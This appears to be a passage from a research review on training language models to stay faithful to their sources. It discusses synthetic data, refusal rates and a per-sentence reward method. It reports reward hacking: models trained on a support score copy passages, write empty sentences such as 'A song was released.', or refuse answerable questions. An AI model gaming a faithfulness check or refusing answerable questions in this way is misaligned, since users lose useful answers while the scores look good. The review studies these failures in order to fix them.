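The SYNTH models did well for so little training, although the largest was slightly less precise than OLMoE. But their training had covered each of these subjects many times. On 600 subjects outside the training articles, Baguettotron-MoE declined to answer 67 per cent of the time, and when it did answer, its precision fell to 62 per cent. OLMoE declined only 7 per cent of the time and kept a precision of 81 per cent. Baguettotron-MoE made 596 contradicted claims and OLMoE made 2,459, but OLMoE also made eleven times as many supported ones. Training on SYNTH gave the model a limited set of facts and made it fairly good at declining questions beyond them.

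The comparison doesn't show that grounding in passages caused the precision. The researchers trained an otherwise identical 600-million-parameter model on plain Wikipedia text, and the SYNTH model scored 14 points higher on open-ended questions, but they don't report the Wikipedia model's factual precision. Training a model on a version of SYNTH written without the passages would test this more directly. Results also depend on the evaluation. When Niklaus and colleagues pretrained a model on SYNTH and gave it tests that suit ordinary web text, it scored 10.0, while one trained on a good web dataset scored 13.8.

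SYNTH's reasoning contains symbols that mark statements as certain or uncertain. These symbols were loosely related to accuracy. For Baguettotron-MoE, 50 per cent of claims were supported when most of the symbols marked certainty, and 41 per cent when most marked uncertainty. The gap was 10 points for the 350-million-parameter model and 4 for the 600-million one, and there was no gap for a 56-million-parameter model. Part of the gap may come from refusals, because the judge sometimes extracted claims about the model itself from refusals and usually marked those claims as neither supported nor contradicted.

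### From faithful rewrites to faithful answers

None of these experiments measured whether the finished model keeps to a source that it receives when someone uses it.

| Data | Faithfulness of the rewritten text | Closed-book precision | Use of a supplied source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynPro | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| RePro | Omissions and contradictions only | Not measured | Reading accuracy only |
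| SYNTH | Not reported | Measured | Accuracy on questions with context only |
| Niklaus and colleagues' data | Not measured | Not measured | Reading accuracy only |

RePro comes closest to linking the first column to the last. On three reading tests, scored so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a small model pretrained on the faithful rewrites scored 7.2. With rewrites produced without the faithfulness rewards, it got practically the same score, 6.8. A model trained on question-and-answer pairs from a much larger generator, with no reward for faithfulness, scored 11.2. Yu and Xiong think these pairs passed on some of the larger generator's knowledge. Practice with the question-and-answer format could also explain the higher score.

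Format probably matters in the other results too. Niklaus and colleagues' best reading scores came from documents rewritten as a table followed by a question about it, a format that resembles the test. In SYNTH, removing the reasoning from the training data raised accuracy from 38.5 to 42.4 per cent on questions with supplied context, although each version was trained only once. Neither comparison varied how faithful the rewritten text was.

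None of these studies shows that pretraining on more faithful rewrites makes a model more faithful to a source it is given later. Yu and Xiong already have models pretrained with and without the faithfulness reward. Fine-tuning both on the same summaries and counting the unsupported claims in their outputs would test this directly.

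## How selecting for faithfulness favours copying, short answers and refusals

When Yu and Xiong trained a model to rephrase web pages, they kept a reward for quality because they expected that a model rewarded only for faithfulness would copy. Question answering and summarisation have the same problem. A source nearly always supports a sentence copied from it, so a model can raise its support score by copying more, without getting better at writing faithful sentences of its own. It can also raise the score by giving short answers or refusing to answer.

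### Why copying raises the score

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied this in models that answer questions from retrieved passages. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words fall in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. All other sentences are authored. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, and the passages support a share s_c of the copied sentences and s_a of the authored ones, the support score is

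R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

When the support rate is 0.80 for sentences the model writes itself and 0.95 for sentences it copies, an answer that is 40 per cent copied scores 0.860. Raising the copied share to 70 per cent lifts the score to 0.905, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Four open models each wrote eight answers to questions from four datasets, and in every case the checker rejected authored sentences more often than copied ones, by a factor of 1.8 to 8.1. Human annotators in RAGTruth also found errors in more of the authored sentences (12.2 per cent) than the copied ones (1.9 per cent), so the gap does not come only from checkers favouring familiar wording.

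Close paraphrases also have an advantage. Among authored sentences, the checker accepted 91 per cent of the third that most resembled a sentence in the passages and 75 per cent of the third that least resembled one. Banning exact copying would therefore still leave some pressure to stay close to the passages' wording.

### Training on the support score

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise its score with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. The prompt told the model to answer in its own words.

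They also tried two standard defences, a KL penalty that discourages the model from moving far from its original output probabilities and a copy penalty that subtracts points for copied words. They then tried preference training (DPO) on pairs of answers ranked by support score, including one set in which both answers in each pair copied almost the same amount.

The table gives results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. Exact match is the share of short reference answers that appear in the model's response.

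| Training | Support score | Copied words (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, equal copying in each pair | 90.4 | 44.9 | 59.7 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

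Plain GRPO raised the score to nearly perfect but made the answers much worse. After training, 81 per cent of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying can't explain the whole rise in the score, because the checker accepted only about 96 per cent of the original model's copied sentences. The trained model must also have learned which sentences were safest to copy.

Llama 3.1 8B raised its support score to 99.8 in a different way, by generating sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5 per cent.

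The penalties mostly replaced one problem with another. With the KL penalty, Qwen copied no more than before, but its answers got shorter and its refusals more than doubled. With the copy penalty, it refused nearly two thirds of the questions. It still scored 92.0, so the checker evidently accepts most statements that the passages don't contain the answer. DPO increased copying even when both answers in each pair copied equally, probably because the better-supported answers also stayed closer to the passages in other ways.

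### Authored-Sentence Credit

GRPO contributes to the problem by rewarding or penalising each answer as a whole. Suppose two answers each have two supported authored sentences. The first also has a copied sentence, so it scores 1. The second also has an unsupported sentence, so it scores 0.67. GRPO makes every sentence in the first answer more probable, including the copied one, and every sentence in the second less probable, including the two supported ones.

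Pham and colleagues propose a method called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which gives each sentence its own reward. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- **Copying:** less than half of the sentence is copied from the passages.
- **Emptiness:** the checker does not accept the sentence when it sees only the question. "The song was released." fails this test if the question is about a song.
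- **Support:** the checker gives a probability p above 0.5 that the passages support the sentence.

A sentence that passes all three earns

r = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

This gives 0.26 when p is 0.6, 0.85 when p is 0.9, and 1 when the checker is certain. A sentence that fails any test earns 0. Training then compares the sentence with every other sentence in the eight answers to the same question, using

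a = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all their credits and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Sentences with a positive value become more probable and those with a negative value less so. In the example of the two answers, the four good sentences become more probable, and the copied and unsupported ones less probable.

The next table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B over five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. Gemma 4 31B, a model from a different family, judged the errors, and a second checker, kept out of training, counted the supported sentences. The "sentence reward" also compares individual sentences but does not test for copying or emptiness.

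| Training | Errors in authored sentences (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 97 | 4.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 83 | 23.3 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 29 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 92 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 109 | 0.2 |

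ASC was the only method that reduced errors without more copying, shorter answers or more refusals, though it didn't always produce the fewest errors. It lowered the error rate in all 20 combinations of four models and five question sets, by a median of 38 per cent. The number of supported authored sentences rose by a median of 46 per cent. Removing the copying test brought copying back, and removing the emptiness test doubled the error rate on one of the unseen sets.

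Human annotators found a smaller improvement than Gemma did. For each of 250 questions, they checked one authored sentence from Llama 3.1 8B before training and one after ASC. They found 33.2 per cent of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8 per cent after, a cut of a quarter. Gemma's figures for the same model and set of questions imply a cut of 38 per cent. When people compared whole answers, they preferred ASC's in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, with the rest tied. Two language models rated the answers about equal.

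The method handles questions that the passages don't answer poorly. When the original models refused a question, the passages usually lacked the answer. Models trained with ASC answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused, and Gemma preferred the refusals to the new answers. ASC doesn't reward refusals, so a developer would need to train separately on unanswerable questions. Close paraphrases also count as authored, although the trained models wrote fewer of them than the originals in 17 of the 20 combinations.

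### Whether filtering has the same effect

These experiments cover reinforcement learning and preference training. Pham and colleagues didn't fine-tune a student on filtered answers, so the claim that filtering creates the same pressure is an inference. Their closest evidence comes from answers the models wrote before training. Picking the best-supported of each model's eight answers raised the share of copied words for every model and set of questions.

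The size of the effect should depend on how the filter works. Suppose 40 per cent of the answers in a pool are entirely copied and the rest entirely authored, each answer has five sentences, and the support rates are the 0.95 and 0.80 used earlier. If errors are independent, a filter that drops every answer with an unsupported sentence keeps 77 per cent of the copied answers and 33 per cent of the authored ones. Copied answers then make up 61 per cent of the training data. Deleting only the unsupported sentences raises the copied share of the text from 40 to 44 per cent. Real answers mix copied and authored sentences, so dropping whole answers should usually have a smaller effect than in this example.

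Refusals can build up in the same way. If 5 per cent of the pool are refusals that always pass, and 64 per cent of the other answers pass, refusals make up 7.6 per cent of what remains.

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) compares two uses of the same entailment model. One was to filter the XSum training data, which left 60 per cent of it, and the other was to reward a summariser, the 11-billion-parameter T5, during reinforcement learning. Human raters judged summaries of 100 articles.

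| Training | Passed by the checker (%) | Fully supported, by human rating (%) | Words also in the article (%) | Length in words | Covers the important points, by human rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 63.9 | 27.3 | 68.9 | 21.7 | 61.6 |
| Filtered examples | 74.5 | 31.3 | 69.2 | 20.7 | 61.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 94.7 | 56.6 | 75.0 | 17.7 | 78.0 |

Filtering shortened the model's summaries by one word and barely changed how much they copied. It also improved faithfulness much less than reinforcement learning did, and its four-point gain in human ratings could be due to chance. A filter can only choose among summaries that journalists have already written, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model try new outputs and repeat whatever scores well.

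Under the stronger pressure, raters more often said that the summaries covered the important points. But the model also learned to leave out details. Roit and colleagues trained it with a more cautious version of the method and examined 60 cases in which the checker's result for a summary changed during training. In 27 of them, the model had removed a detail such as a time or place. A version of T5 with 220 million parameters learned to write summaries half as long as the human ones.

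Other filtering experiments also found little shortening. Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, kept only examples that scored above the bottom quarter on each of three checkers. The average length of the remaining human summaries did not change in XSum and XL-Sum, and rose from 54 to 56 words in CNN/Daily Mail. Models trained on the filtered XSum and XL-Sum data scored slightly higher on BLANC, which measures how much a summary helps a language model guess hidden words in the article. This is weak evidence that their summaries kept more information, because copying the article's words could also raise the score.

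In the experiment with 45 languages, Aharoni and colleagues also trained a model on the human summaries whose wording overlapped most with their articles. The checker passed 67.4 per cent of that model's summaries, compared with 69.6 per cent for a model trained on a random sample of the same size. So the benefit of their entailment filter probably didn't come from favouring copied wording, although their overlap measure also depends on the lengths of the article and summary.

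### More faithful or only more extractive

A summary is extractive if it reuses the source's wording. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked whether methods that seem to make summarisers more faithful only make them more extractive. They sorted the Gigaword headlines by the share of words taken from the article extract, split them into quarters and fine-tuned a copy of BART on each. Nobody had checked these training sets for faithfulness, so comparing the four models shows how much faithfulness a developer can gain from extraction alone.

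| Training | Words also in the source (%) | Faithful, by human rating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least extractive quarter | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| All headlines | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| All headlines, loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 |
| All headlines, unsupported words ignored | 78.2 | 86.3 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 |

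Loss truncation, which ignores the examples a model finds hardest to predict, raised faithfulness by 3.8 points. But its score was slightly below the 87.8 per cent that a straight line between the third and fourth quarters predicts for an equally extractive model. Training that ignored words a checker had marked as unsupported also scored below the line, although it scored above the equivalent line on a second dataset, Wikihow. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from these methods comes from copying more of the source.

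Their figures are also consistent with loss truncation having corrected some real errors. The model trained on all the headlines was nearly four points below the line, and the extra extraction after loss truncation should have added less than one point. Loss truncation's advantage disappears only when it is compared with models trained on a quarter of the data, whose targets were more uniform. The ratings cover 200 articles, too few to settle differences of a point.

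A plausible reason loss truncation favours extraction is that summarisers learn extractive examples first, as *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) reports. Those examples therefore have low losses, and truncation keeps them. To get less extractive summaries on some datasets, the researchers did the opposite and ignored the easiest words.

The selector in the last row shows that headlines can be more faithful without copying more. It takes one headline from each of the four quarter models and chooses the least extractive one that a checker accepts. Its headlines were less extractive and slightly more faithful than those of the model trained on everything. A developer could filter generated data similarly by producing several answers to each question and keeping the least copied one that passes the check, though this would need testing.

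Dreyer, Liu and colleagues also found in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) that summaries generally become less faithful as they move away from the source's wording, but the rate depends on factors such as the training data. With the training method in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023), summaries became both more faithful and less tied to the source's wording.

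Hospital records provide another exception. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* compares two versions of BART, one trained on fully extractive revisions of doctors' text and the other on freer revisions. The second model used fewer unsupported medical terms (7.4 per cent against 9.1) and included more of the supported ones.

### When copying is useful

In law and medicine, a small change of wording can change the meaning. If a contract says a tenant "may" end a lease after 30 days' written notice, a summary that says "must", or leaves out "written", could cost someone money. Drug doses and warnings are also safer in their original words. A developer may reasonably want the model to quote such passages, and Pham and colleagues accept that an ordinary faithfulness reward already works for this.

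*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes a method that deliberately encourages copying. One prompt tells a model to write an answer that reuses the source's text. Another gives a reviewer the answer's copying score and asks for revisions, such as using more of the source if the score is too low and removing facts that the source doesn't contain. The reviewer also checks that the answer addresses the question, because a clause copied exactly from a contract can still come from the wrong part of it.

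However, quoting a source doesn't replace explaining it. Someone who asks whether they can leave a flat in March needs the clause applied to their dates. The model could quote the clause and then explain it in its own words. The developer could then match the quotation against the source text and use a checker for the explanation. If the two shared one support score, the accurate quotation would hide errors in the explanation.

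### What to report beside faithfulness

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Copying | The share of copied words, and separate support rates for copied and authored sentences |
| Length | Words per answer, and the numbers of supported and unsupported claims |
| Coverage | The share of the important points in a reference answer or source that the output includes |
| Refusals | Separate refusal rates for questions that the source does and doesn't answer |

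In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), researchers asked one model for short, neutral and detailed answers to the same 50 questions, with the same retrieved passages. The short answers scored higher for faithfulness than the detailed ones, but the detailed ones scored higher once the researchers controlled for length.

Counting supported claims isn't enough either, because a model can add true statements that don't help the reader. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes this in an experiment on factual accuracy. When researchers rewarded only the share of correct claims, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 43.5 per cent of the time. Adding a reward for detail lowered this to 36.9 per cent, as the model padded its answers with general facts. Rewarding accuracy and relevance instead raised it to 54.4 per cent.

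A coverage score would catch much of this. Pham and colleagues had Gemma split reference answers into key points and check which ones each model included. The original models covered 45.0 per cent of these points on average and those trained with ASC covered 46.8 per cent, while the copy penalty reduced coverage to 31.4 per cent.

The total number of refusals can mislead. Nearly half of the refusals after training with the copy penalty were on questions that the passages answered at least in part, compared with about 15 per cent of the original models' refusals. Refusals also change which answers a faithfulness score includes. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) reports a test with 608 answerable questions and 128 without enough evidence. A model that rarely refused was at a disadvantage because its score included answers it should not have attempted. When the researchers estimated scores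 for answerable questions only, the possible ranges for the original and fine-tuned models overlapped in 6 of 12 comparisons. The fairest comparison uses the questions that both models answered, with the refusal rates reported separately.
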